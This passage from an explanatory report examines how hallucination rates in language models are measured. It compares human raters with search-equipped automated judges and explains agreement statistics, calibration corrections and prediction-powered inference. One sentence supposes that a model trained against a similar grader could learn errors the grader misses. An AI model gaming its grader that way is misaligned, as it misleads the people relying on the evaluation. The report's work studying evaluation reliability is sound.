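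Liao and Sundar tested a more direct way to get people to check. Some participants in their experiment saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the reply, and clicking it was required for some and optional for others. Another group had neither. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so.

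Nahar and colleagues did find that a warning helped, but the improvements were small, and Liao and Sundar's study may have missed an effect of that size. Nahar and colleagues showed a written warning 18 times to each of 212 people. Liao and Sundar's participants saw one reply each, and if they were split evenly among the four options, only about 120 of them saw the icon.

People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so the version with the compulsory button is better evidence that checking itself reduces trust. Every reply in the experiment was false, so the result would have looked just as good if the button had made people distrust everything. Nahar and colleagues avoided this problem by including true answers, and a test of the button should do the same.

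### What might help trained raters

The remedies these experiments tested were warnings, access to other sources and a button for checking. None varied the time allowed, trained only some participants, or paid some of them for accuracy, although these are what an organisation that employs raters can most easily control.

The evidence on expertise is also thin. Among Yazan and colleagues' participants, those who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but knowing how the tool fails is different from knowing about forests or tigers. Hosking and colleagues found more errors than their crowdworkers did, but they had designed the study and probably took more care, so their knowledge of the subjects may explain little of the difference. An experiment to measure the value of expertise would have to give specialists and non-specialists the same answers, time and sources.

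Hosking and colleagues suggest using a trained and motivated pool of annotators, or several annotators per item with careful aggregation. How well the second option works depends heavily on how the judgments are combined. Suppose three people judge each answer independently, and each recognises a minor hallucination 28.6% of the time, the rate Nahar and colleagues found across both groups. If the team requires a majority to call an answer false, it will miss 80% of minor hallucinations, compared with 71% for one person alone. Majority voting does worse in this case because each person misses more minor hallucinations than they catch.

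The team could instead investigate any answer that at least one person fails to recognise as true. It would miss at most about 36% of the minor hallucinations. But each person failed to recognise a true answer about 28% of the time, so the team would also have to investigate about 62% of the true answers. That could still be worthwhile if an expert looked up every disputed claim, though it might be simpler to have the expert check everything. People's mistakes also aren't independent, since a persuasive answer is likely to persuade all three, so adding people would help less than these figures suggest.

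Style may be easier to deal with, because splitting a response into separate claims before rating it removes most of the confident or friendly wording. "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931" sounds much the same whether it came from a charming answer or a hesitant one. None of these experiments tested whether splitting responses makes raters more accurate. An easy way to test it would be to have one group judge the claims on their own and another judge them within the original response, with the same sources and the same amount of time.

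## Agreement studies: automated judges compared with human raters

Most automated fact-checkers split a response into separate claims and can then look up every one, which few paid raters have time to do. Developers usually justify these judges by how often they agree with human raters. But people miss many false statements, so when a judge and a rater disagree, either may be wrong.

### How a search-equipped judge works

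*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design, adapted from an earlier method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). To check the council chatbot's answer about the Harwick Bridge, a language model would first break it into self-contained facts, such as "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931". For each fact, it would then search the web (up to three times by default), read the results, and mark the fact true or false with a short explanation.

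In the last step, a language model reads the two responses and a list of their facts, each marked with a tick or a cross, and picks the better response. A team measuring a hallucination rate would count the crosses instead.

A mistake at any step can make the result wrong. If the first step leaves out the opening date, no later step will check it. If the search finds only the encyclopaedia entry, the judge will probably accept 1931, just as a hurried rater would. This judge also has to choose between true and false even when the search finds nothing relevant. OpenAI's o3 grader could answer "unsure", but a team then has to decide how to count those answers. OpenAI also gave o3 the full response with each batch of claims, so the judge still saw any confident or friendly wording, even though the response had been split into claims.

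A judge's small error rate on individual claims can produce a large error in the hallucination rate for whole responses. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of true claims, a model that makes only true claims will have a measured claim-level hallucination rate of 5%. If each response contains ten claims and the false alarms are independent, about 40% of responses will have at least one flagged claim (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

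Searching can also introduce errors. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models a set of questions, half of which had no definite answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it reduced the abstention rate on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. For o4-mini, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse. These models were answering questions rather than judging claims, but a judge that searches for an unverifiable claim could make a similar mistake by treating loosely related results as support.

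### What 75% agreement can mean

OpenAI tested the web-connected grader it used on GPT-5 by having people label the same claims. The grader and the human raters agreed on 75% of them. The system card's section on hallucinations doesn't report how many claims the raters labelled, what expertise they had or whether they could search the web. It also doesn't correct the 75% for chance agreement.

Even with those details, agreement alone couldn't show whether the grader or the people were more accurate. Suppose the only labels are true and false, the judge is right with probability j, a person is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

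agreement = jh + (1 − j)(1 − h)

Swapping j and h leaves the result unchanged, so very different situations give almost the same figure:

| Judge's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 74% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 85% | 85% | 74.5% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% |

If the errors aren't independent, both could be less accurate than this, because shared mistakes also count as agreement.

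OpenAI's staff were therefore right to look at the disagreements. With only two labels, either the grader or the person is right in each disagreement, so checking them shows which is more accurate overall. For example, if the grader was right in 60% of the disagreements, it was right and the person wrong on 15% of all claims, and the reverse on 10%, making the grader 5 percentage points more accurate. But OpenAI didn't publish this share. It reported only that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than people did, which could be true of a grader that also raised more false alarms. To find out how accurate either was, staff would also have to check some claims on which they agreed.

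OpenAI's 75% agreement figure isn't corrected for chance, which matters more than usual here. On ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the grader marked about 13% of the claims by o3 and GPT-4o as incorrect. If people had flagged 13% of the same claims at random, they would have agreed with the grader on about 77% of them, more than OpenAI observed. Presumably the sample used to measure agreement contained more errors than ordinary traffic, or people flagged a very different share of claims from the grader. If people and the grader had each flagged half the claims, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.5.

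Having two people label each claim would have removed much of the ambiguity. If people are 80% accurate, with independent errors, two of them will agree on 68% of claims. If they are 90% accurate, they will agree on 82%. More generally, if two equally accurate people agree on a share A of claims, their accuracy is

h = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

and the earlier formula then gives the judge's accuracy. This works only if the errors are independent, however, since raters who share mistakes look more accurate than they are.

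OpenAI disclosed less about its method a year later. The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra system card includes no description of a grader and no agreement figure. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. OpenAI's main measure is a response-level error rate, which false alarms can inflate considerably.

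OpenAI's second measure, whether the model repeats an error that a user reported, combines human and automated judgement well. A person has already identified the suspected error, so the grader only has to check whether the model repeats it. But users can be wrong about what is false, and they report only what they notice, so a model could score well because its errors had become harder to spot.

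The choice of conversations may also favour Astra, because they come from users who reported errors in earlier models. If many of those errors were Sol's, the test contains many questions that Sol got wrong, and a new model of equal ability would probably do better on them. The hallucination section doesn't include the number that came from Sol.

### Errors that researchers planted

If researchers plant the errors themselves, they don't have to rely on raters for the right answer. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 100 questions, usually about five sentences long. They then inserted one to three errors into one answer, such as a wrong name, number or date, while trying not to change its style. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer. In one pair, one answer gave the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys, and the other gave the correct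 number, eight.

Three non-experts compared every pair and called 18% of pairs a tie. In the rest, they chose the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time. If they had guessed on the ties, their accuracy would have been about 72%. Findeis and colleagues don't say whether the raters could search the web, so it isn't clear whether the raters failed to find the errors or had no way to look them up.

GPT-4o's results depended heavily on its instructions:

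| Instructions to GPT-4o | Without the fact-checking procedure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Write an answer first, then compare | 78% | 80% |

With the short prompt, the fact-checking procedure raised GPT-4o from below the human raters to slightly above them. With the longer prompt, the difference was only about two pairs, which could easily be chance. The longer prompt improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 percentage points without search, so the model had evidently already learned many of the facts but didn't use them when it only had to pick an answer. Search would presumably help more with facts a model hasn't learned, such as the opening date of a minor bridge.

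Web access alone may not make a judge more accurate. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without the step-by-step procedure, its accuracy did not notably improve. With the longer prompt, it also often failed to give its verdict in the required format. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may need less guidance.

The comparison with people is less decisive because, with 100 pairs, the standard error on a score of 80% is about 4 percentage points, so GPT-4o's lead over the human raters could be partly luck. The experiment suggests that a search-equipped judge can match non-experts at finding planted errors, but it can't show how the judge compares with trained raters who have good sources and plenty of time.

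### Judges that have the reference answer

Automated judges and human raters agree more easily when both know the right answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 language models as judges of 1,994 answers to questions from six collections, including technical questions and corporate documents. Both the models and the human experts compared each answer with a reference answer. The experts scored an answer 1 if it fully answered the question, 0.5 if it partly answered it, and 0 if it failed to answer it or contradicted the facts.

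Three experts scored every answer. Each had a degree, relevant expertise and experience of similar work, and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before starting. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.801, far higher than the agreement between crowdworkers judging facts in the perception experiments. The training and the reference answers probably both helped.

Han and colleagues tested the models in two stages. First, a model's scores had to correlate at 0.80 or higher with the experts' average, and 36 models passed. But correlation is unaffected by consistent strictness or leniency. A judge that scored every answer 0.3 points below the experts would correlate with them perfectly, yet make the answers look much less accurate. The second stage therefore compared each model's kappa with the experts to the experts' kappa with one another. Of the 27 models that passed both stages, 23 agreed with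 the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and four agreed with the experts more closely than that. The highest kappa was 0.813.

The distinction between these 23 and the four others is less precise than it sounds, because Han and colleagues based it on the standard deviation of the experts' kappas, and three experts make only three pairs. The published scores also imply a human average closer to 0.78 than 0.80. With either average, the best models came very close to human agreement on this task.

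A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by making fewer mistakes. If three people are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, each pair will agree on 82% of true-or-false labels, while a perfect judge would agree with each person on 90%. A judge that had learned to predict the majority view would have a similar advantage, even when the majority was wrong. Han and colleagues say that very high agreement could mean either better reliability or an oversimplified judgement.

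Newer models did not necessarily agree more with the experts. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, had the highest correlation with the experts, at 0.880, while the chat version of GPT-5 ranked 33rd, at 0.809. GPT-5 may have been a worse judge, or it may have applied a stricter standard than the experts did. The study doesn't show which, because it treats the experts' scores as correct.

This is good evidence for using automated judges on tests such as SimpleQA, which supply a reference answer for each question, but weak evidence about fact-checking, because no one had to find the answer. If the reference had wrongly given 1931 for the Harwick Bridge, an expert and an automated judge would have counted as agreeing even if both had rejected the correct date.

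### Strict and lenient judges

Without a reference answer, automated judges can produce very different rates from the same claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) checked 11,943 claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had made while citing a YouTube video. Three judges from different companies received the same instructions and each video's transcript, title, description and upload date. They decided whether this text supported the claim, which tests faithfulness to the video rather than factual accuracy.

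Two human annotators also labelled about a hundred claims each:

| Judge | Claims marked unsupported, depending on subject | Agreement with first annotator | Agreement with second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0% | 90.2% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5% | 80.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7% | 82.4% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.2 flagged two to three times as many claims as the other judges, mostly for overstatement. Yet it agreed with the second annotator on only one fewer claim than Gemini did. That agreement figure alone gives little reason to prefer either judge, but the choice could triple the reported hallucination rate.

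All three judges agreed less with the first annotator than with the second. The annotators may have applied different standards, or the first may have received harder claims, since most of their samples didn't overlap. They agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. Having both annotators label every claim would have shown whether the difference came from the annotators or the claims.

The samples also provide only weak evidence about how many errors Gemini missed. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini had passed and flagged, although in the full audit it passed about 11,400 and flagged only about 560. The second annotator found no unsupported claims among the 50 or so passed claims in the sample, an observed false acceptance rate of zero. But if 5.8% of all passed claims were unsupported, a random sample of 50 would still contain none of them about one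 time in twenty. At 5.8%, Gemini would have missed about 660 unsupported claims, more than it flagged. To rule this out, the annotators would have had to check many more passed claims.

A judge can also be wrong because it lacks some of the evidence. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello later gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos as well as the text for 997 claims. It had originally marked about half of these claims as supported. With the videos, it marked 62.6% as supported, or about 125 more claims. Some details that looked invented were presumably visible on screen but absent from the transcript.

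### Consistency and agreement between judges

Automated judges can agree with each other more often than they agree with people, so using several judges, or running one several times, may not substitute for human raters. In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's audit, Gemini and Grok agreed with each other on over 96% of claims, more often than Grok agreed with either annotator. Xie and colleagues found that three judges agreed on about 90% of responses, while their judge matched human labels on 84%. These figures may come from different samples, but one explanation is that language models trained on similar text make similar mistakes, in which case a second judge adds less than an independent check would.

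Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a larger gap between two small judges and people. Nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100 for overall quality. Two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each scored every response three times:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
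| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

Llama was the more consistent judge, but its scores were further from people's. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with the human average. A team that tested the judges by repeating the evaluation or comparing their scores with each other would have overestimated how well they matched human judgement.

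This study provides limited evidence about judging factual accuracy because the responses came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and the scores covered writing and reasoning as well as facts. On factual questions alone, the judges did better, with correlations of 0.592 and 0.678. The human scores also had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is surprisingly high for nine people independently using a 100-point scale. These details don't affect the main point, because a judge can be perfectly consistent while making the same mistake every time.

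### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

A judge may be most likely to miss the mistakes it would make itself. Findeis and colleagues collected 116 school-level maths problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, and paired its answer to each with the reference answer. In one problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and brings in $7.50 a year after expenses, and the question is how many years it takes for the owner to start earning money. GPT-4o answered 12, but after 12 years the owner has only broken even, so the reference answer is 13.

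On maths problems that researchers had selected for GPT-4o's mistakes, judges based on GPT-4o chose the reference answer only about 56% of the time, even when they could run code to check the arithmetic. On another set of maths problems, not selected this way, the same kind of judge scored about 93%. The sets differ in other ways, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a reason to test a judge on errors made by the model it will assess, since a high score on other errors may not carry over.

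Reference answers can also be wrong. Findeis and colleagues checked the 116 problems against publicly reported errors in the source collection and found two where GPT-4o's answer was correct and the reference wasn't. They then solved the rest by hand and found no more. The tool-equipped judges had consistently preferred GPT-4o's answers to those two problems and had been marked wrong for it.

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. For 310 difficult programming problems, Findeis and colleagues paired a working solution with a faulty one by GPT-4. Judges from the same family of models picked the working solution only 26–42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They may have preferred code that resembled their own, but GPT-4 wrote all of the faulty solutions and none of the working ones, so a general preference for tidy-looking code would produce the same result.

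Running the code largely fixed the problem. The judge with the longer prompt improved from 38% to 72%, because it had evidence that didn't depend on how the code looked. Web search can provide similar evidence for factual claims, though a search result is harder to interpret than a program that fails.

Judge models aren't always more lenient toward text from a related model. In the YouTube audit, Gemini 3 Flash flagged few claims by another Gemini model, but Grok, from a different company, flagged about as few. GPT-5.2 was much stricter, so a team that compared only Gemini and GPT-5.2 might have mistaken a difference in standards for favouritism.

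Favouritism could also make an improvement look smaller than it is. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on long factual answers, with o3 as the judge. If o3 passed its own false claims more often than those of gpt-5-thinking, the real improvement would be larger. The real improvement could be smaller if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 against a similar grader and so taught it to make errors that o3 misses. Human checks of a sample of the claims o3 passed from each model would help to distinguish these possibilities.

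## Combining human raters and automated judges

An automated judge can cheaply label thousands of answers in the time careful people take to label a few hundred, but its mistakes distort the overall result. Teams that use both usually have the judge score nearly everything, while people write or approve the questions and scoring rules, settle disputed cases and audit the judge. People also label a calibration sample, a set of answers that the judge labels too. This sample makes the judge's figures usable because it shows how often the judge is wrong and in which direction.

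### Two benchmarks that divide the work

*HalluHard*, a benchmark by Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Many of the legal questions came from an earlier study, and GPT-5-mini generated the research and medical ones. Domain experts reviewed the generated questions. Another model then played the user, generating two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test had to cite a source for every factual claim.

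Outside programming, a judge built on GPT-5-mini extracts the claims, searches for each cited source and opens it, including PDFs. It then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. The older fact-checker SAFE reads only search-engine snippets, so it can reject a true claim when the relevant passage is deeper in the document.

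Even the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%. That figure averages three claim-level rates with a response-level rate for programming, where one invented function makes the whole response count as hallucinated. The judge can also be so strict about citations that a true claim counts as a hallucination. It failed one reference because the article ended on page 645 and the citation listed its last page as 644.

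To check the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours extracting and assessing more than 120 claims from ten responses about research papers. The judge evaluated up to 1,500 claims per model on this subject, which would take the students about 125 hours at the same pace. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of claims when deciding whether the reference was right, and on 87.9% when deciding whether the source supported the claim. It also found every claim the students had extracted, plus three valid ones that both students had missed.

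Ten responses is a small sample, though, and the human checks covered only research papers and legal cases. For the legal cases, one annotator looked at 100 of the judge's decisions and recorded whether they agreed. They agreed 86% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotator apparently knew the judge's verdict, which may have raised the figure.

In OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, physicians write the rubrics that an automated judge uses to score answers to health questions. The physicians supply the medical expertise in advance, so the judge has the easier job of deciding whether a response meets a written criterion. But physicians can't anticipate every false statement a model might make, so a rubric may not cover an unusual one.

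In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction, so a judge that agrees with people 88% of the time could misestimate the hallucination rate by up to 12 percentage points. On research papers, Opus 4.5 with web search had a rate of 29.6%. If the judge disagreed with people on 12% of those claims, the rate by human standards could be anywhere from about 18% to 42%. The extremes occur only if all the errors go in the same direction, since opposite errors partly cancel out. To find out how much they cancel, a team has to measure the two kinds of error separately.

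### Correcting the flag rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that it flags, which is 1 minus its false acceptance rate. Its specificity is the share of clean answers that it passes. Suppose the council's judge flags 12% of the chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If h is the true response-level hallucination rate, the judge correctly flags 0.80 × h of all answers and wrongly flags 0.05 × (1 − h), so

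flag rate = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 9.3%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 contain a hallucination. The judge flags 75 of these and 45 clean answers, for a total of 120. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

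Without the correction, this judge overstates hallucination rates below 20% and understates rates above 20%. A model with a true rate of 5% would appear to have 8.75%, and one with 35% would appear to have 31.25%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 22.5. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that any imperfect judge that is better than chance overstates low rates and understates high ones, although the threshold between the two depends on the judge's error rates.

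The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and specificity matters most when hallucinations are rare. If the council's judge had a specificity of 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 6.8% instead of 9.3%. The team therefore has to include this uncertainty in its margin of error. With F for the flag rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, the formula that Lee and colleagues use becomes, approximately,

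standard error² = [F(1 − F)/n + h² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − h)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of answers that the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of hallucinated and clean answers in the calibration sample. If the judge scores 10,000 answers and people label a random 400, of which about 37 contain hallucinations, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. More than two-thirds of the variance comes from the uncertainty about specificity.

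If the council ignored the judge and reported the share of those 400 answers that people marked as hallucinated, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, slightly smaller than with the judge's 10,000 labels. Lee and colleagues work out when adding a judge makes an estimate less precise. Their result implies that a judge equally good at recognising hallucinated and clean answers must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on human labels alone, even when half the answers are wrong. If only 10% are wrong, it must be right about 93% of the time.

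None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks measure preferences, so these results don't show how often a fact-checking judge would be good enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses the same labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on a smaller set. Suppose the judge again flags 12% of 10,000 answers. People and the judge both label another 400, drawn at random from the same conversations:

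| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person flags | 32 (8%) | 8 (2%) | 40 (10%) |
| Person passes | 20 (5%) | 340 (85%) | 360 (90%) |
| Total | 52 (13%) | 348 (87%) | 400 |

On these 400, people flagged 10% and the judge flagged 13%, a difference of −3 points. The estimate is therefore 12% − 3% = 9%.

This is lower than the 10% that people found because the method adjusts the human figure for chance differences between the two sets. The judge flagged 13% of the small set but only 12% of the large one, which suggests that the 400 answers happened to include a few more hallucinations than usual.

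To get the standard error, count the human-minus-judge difference as −1 for the 5% of answers that only the judge flagged, +1 for the 2% that only the person flagged, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691. The standard error is then

√(0.0691/400 + 0.12 × 0.88/10,000) ≈ 1.35 percentage points

compared with √(0.10 × 0.90/400) = 1.5 points for the human labels alone.

That is a small improvement for 10,000 extra labels, because simply adding the difference trusts the judge too much. Dorner and colleagues describe a weighted version, λ × (the combined estimate) + (1 − λ) × (the human average). The best weight is

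λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)]

where n is the number of human-labelled answers and N the number that only the judge labelled. In this example, λ is about 0.57, so the estimate becomes 0.57 × 9% + 0.43 × 10% ≈ 9.4%. The standard error falls to about 1.1 points, as if people had labelled about 700 answers instead of 400. With the best weight, the judge can't make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. If its labels are useless, λ is zero and the method ignores them.

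The judge can help more if it reports a probability instead of a yes or no, because a yes or no doesn't distinguish an answer with a 55% chance of being false from one with a 99% chance. Dorner and colleagues found that reporting probabilities consistently improved efficiency on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) extends the idea to studies that use a model's labels as variables in a regression.

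### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Adding more judge labels can't make up for a judge whose labels correlate weakly with human ones. As the number of answers labeled only by the judge grows, the value of each human label approaches a limit of 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. In the council's example, ρ² is about 0.44, so 400 human labels are worth at most about 716, however many answers the judge labels.

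Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of combining random samples of these yes-or-no labels can beat this limit. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's labels are wrong at least as often as the model's answers are. With such a judge, a team still needs at least half as many human labels to reach a given precision as it would need without one.

A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model hallucinates in 1% of its answers and a judge mislabels 1% of all answers. The most useful judge with that error rate would catch every hallucination and make all its mistakes by flagging clean answers. It would flag 2% of answers, and half of those would be hallucinations. Since every unflagged answer would be clean, the judge's labels would remove about half of the original uncertainty. A judge with the same error rate that missed some hallucinations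 would remove less.

The limit matters most for the newest models, which developers most need to measure. The council's judge disagrees with people on 7% of answers, while the chatbot is wrong on 10%, so the judge is more accurate than the chatbot. If the chatbot improved until it was wrong on 5%, and the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, most of the judge's flags would be false alarms. The 400 human labels would then be worth at most about 580 labels, down from about 716. A better judge would restore the saving, but only until chatbots improved again.

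Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers. The saving was often much less than a factor of two, and exceeded it only when the strongest models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The theorem still applies to newer judges, because it depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

A weak judge can also rank models in the wrong order if nobody corrects it. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 true-or-false questions and grades models against its own answers. Model A gets those 80 right and five more. Model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. A matches the judge on 95 questions, including the 15 that both get wrong, while B matches it on only 90, so the better model gets the lower score. In a less extreme test, the judge was Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of MMLU correctly, and it ranked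 the top ten models badly out of order.

If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises to a factor of four. This is plausible when judging is easier than answering. For example, opening a cited paper to check a claim is probably easier than recalling the paper correctly, so a judge like the one in *HalluHard* might save more than half the labels when it grades a model that can't search. To increase the saving, Dorner and colleagues also suggest dividing the answers into groups on which the judge performs differently, although in their experiments this rarely gained more than a factor of two over ordinary grouped sampling.

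The mathematics also applies to human judges. Like automated judges, crowdworkers who miss many errors are cheap and biased, and a team could correct their labels with a smaller set from experts. If the crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the model they are judging, the same factor-of-two limit applies.

### When the labelled sample misleads

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-labelled answers resemble the rest. Suppose the council takes its 400 answers from conversations that users complained about, and half of those answers contain hallucinations. With the same sensitivity and specificity as in the table, the judge would flag about 43% of the 400, so the human-minus-judge difference would be about +7 points. Adding this to the 12% flag rate on ordinary conversations gives an estimate of 19%, roughly double the true rate of 8.7%.

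The sensitivity and specificity correction avoids this mistake. It uses the complaints only to estimate how often the judge flags hallucinated and clean answers, so it still gives 8.7%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, even though it can be less precise. But it assumes that the judge catches the same share of hallucinations in both sets. If users mostly complain about obvious errors, the judge will probably look more sensitive on the complaints than it is on ordinary answers.

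The same problem arises when a team calibrates its judge on one model and applies the correction to another. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 10% of answers, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 for both, but it catches 80% of the first model's hallucinations and only 60% of the second's. The judge would flag 12.5% of the first model's answers and 10.5% of the second's. Correcting both with the first model's figures gives estimated hallucination rates of 10% and 7.3%, so the second model appears better only because the judge misses more of its hallucinations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that teams justify any calibration they share between models, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong model look better when two are nearly tied. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an estimator that can allow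 for a judge whose accuracy varies between kinds of output.

None of these methods corrects errors in the human labels. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the truth, once an agreed procedure has settled disagreements. Suppose a model hallucinates in 10% of its answers, a perfect judge flags exactly those answers, and human raters notice only 70% of the hallucinations. The raters will flag 7% of all answers, so the human-minus-judge difference will be −3 points, and prediction-powered inference will change the judge's correct estimate of 10% to an incorrect 7%. More human labels would only shrink the margin of error around 7%.

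Calibrating an automated judge on human labels copies the raters' mistakes to every answer the judge scores, which could easily make its results worse. If OpenAI's web-connected grader did catch more errors than the people who labelled the same claims, calibrating it on their labels could have made its figures less accurate. A few hundred labels from people with good sources and plenty of time are therefore probably more useful than several thousand quick ones.

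### Testing whether a judge can replace raters

Some teams want to stop using human raters for a task altogether. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether an LLM judge can replace them. The test needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each item, it compares how well the model's label and that rater's label match the labels of the remaining raters. The model beats the rater if it does well enough in this comparison over all the items. The process is repeated for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. If the model beats at least half of the raters, the team can use the model in place of its raters.

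"Well enough" includes an allowance for models being cheaper, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose an expert's label is closer to the other experts' on 25% of items, the model's is closer on 10%, and they tie on the rest. The expert is ahead by 15 points, but with enough items the model still wins, because the allowance for experts is 20 points. Passing the test therefore means only that the model isn't much worse than an expert at predicting what other experts will say.

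This test rewards a model for predicting what other raters will say, which can be the wrong goal for factual accuracy. For example, two of the three raters wrongly accepted the Harwick Bridge claim. A model that correctly rejects the claim ties with all three raters, while a model that wrongly accepts it ties with those two and beats the third, who was right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under this scoring always predicts the majority vote. They intended the test for cases without verified labels. They also offer a variant that compares the model with a single expert, which is probably better for fact-checking, provided the expert looks things up.

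They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o. At least one model passed on nine of the ten with some form of prompt, but the results varied within tasks. When experts rated summaries on four qualities, most models passed for coherence and relevance and failed for fluency and consistency. Consistency, or whether the summary's facts match its source, is the quality closest to hallucination. So a model that could replace raters for judging how well a summary reads might still be a poor replacement for checking its facts.

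Human labels can also improve the judge before the test. On the summaries as a whole, no model passed with instructions alone, but two did after seeing four examples with human scores. Calderon and colleagues think the examples brought the models' use of the scale closer to the experts'.

The original test requires all raters to label the same items, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether the mixed group agrees about as well as the all-human one. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the setups with real data, depending mainly on the task. Like the original, this version measures whether a model preserves what human raters agree on, so it has the same problem when they agree on something false.

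### Showing raters the judge's verdict

A team can also combine people and models by showing raters a model's judgment. This can save time, but raters may copy that judgment instead of forming their own.

Si and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared people who checked claims using ChatGPT's explanations with people who used search results. Those with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this problem, but didn't make them significantly more accurate than search results did. Explanations therefore save time mainly when the model is right, and raters can't know in advance when it is.

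OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in 2024, points out specific problems in computer code instead of arguing for a verdict. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it found alone and reported fewer invented ones. The help probably worked better with code because a reviewer can inspect the line in question or run the program. To check a criticism of a factual claim as easily, a rater would need similar evidence, such as a link to a source.

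In the crowdworker study that Tallam describes in the Hindustan Times, a model's suggestions influenced the workers' labels. When researchers later tested the model against those labels, its measured performance was artificially high. This is a problem for anyone who calibrates a judge, and even a moderate effect would matter for factual labels.

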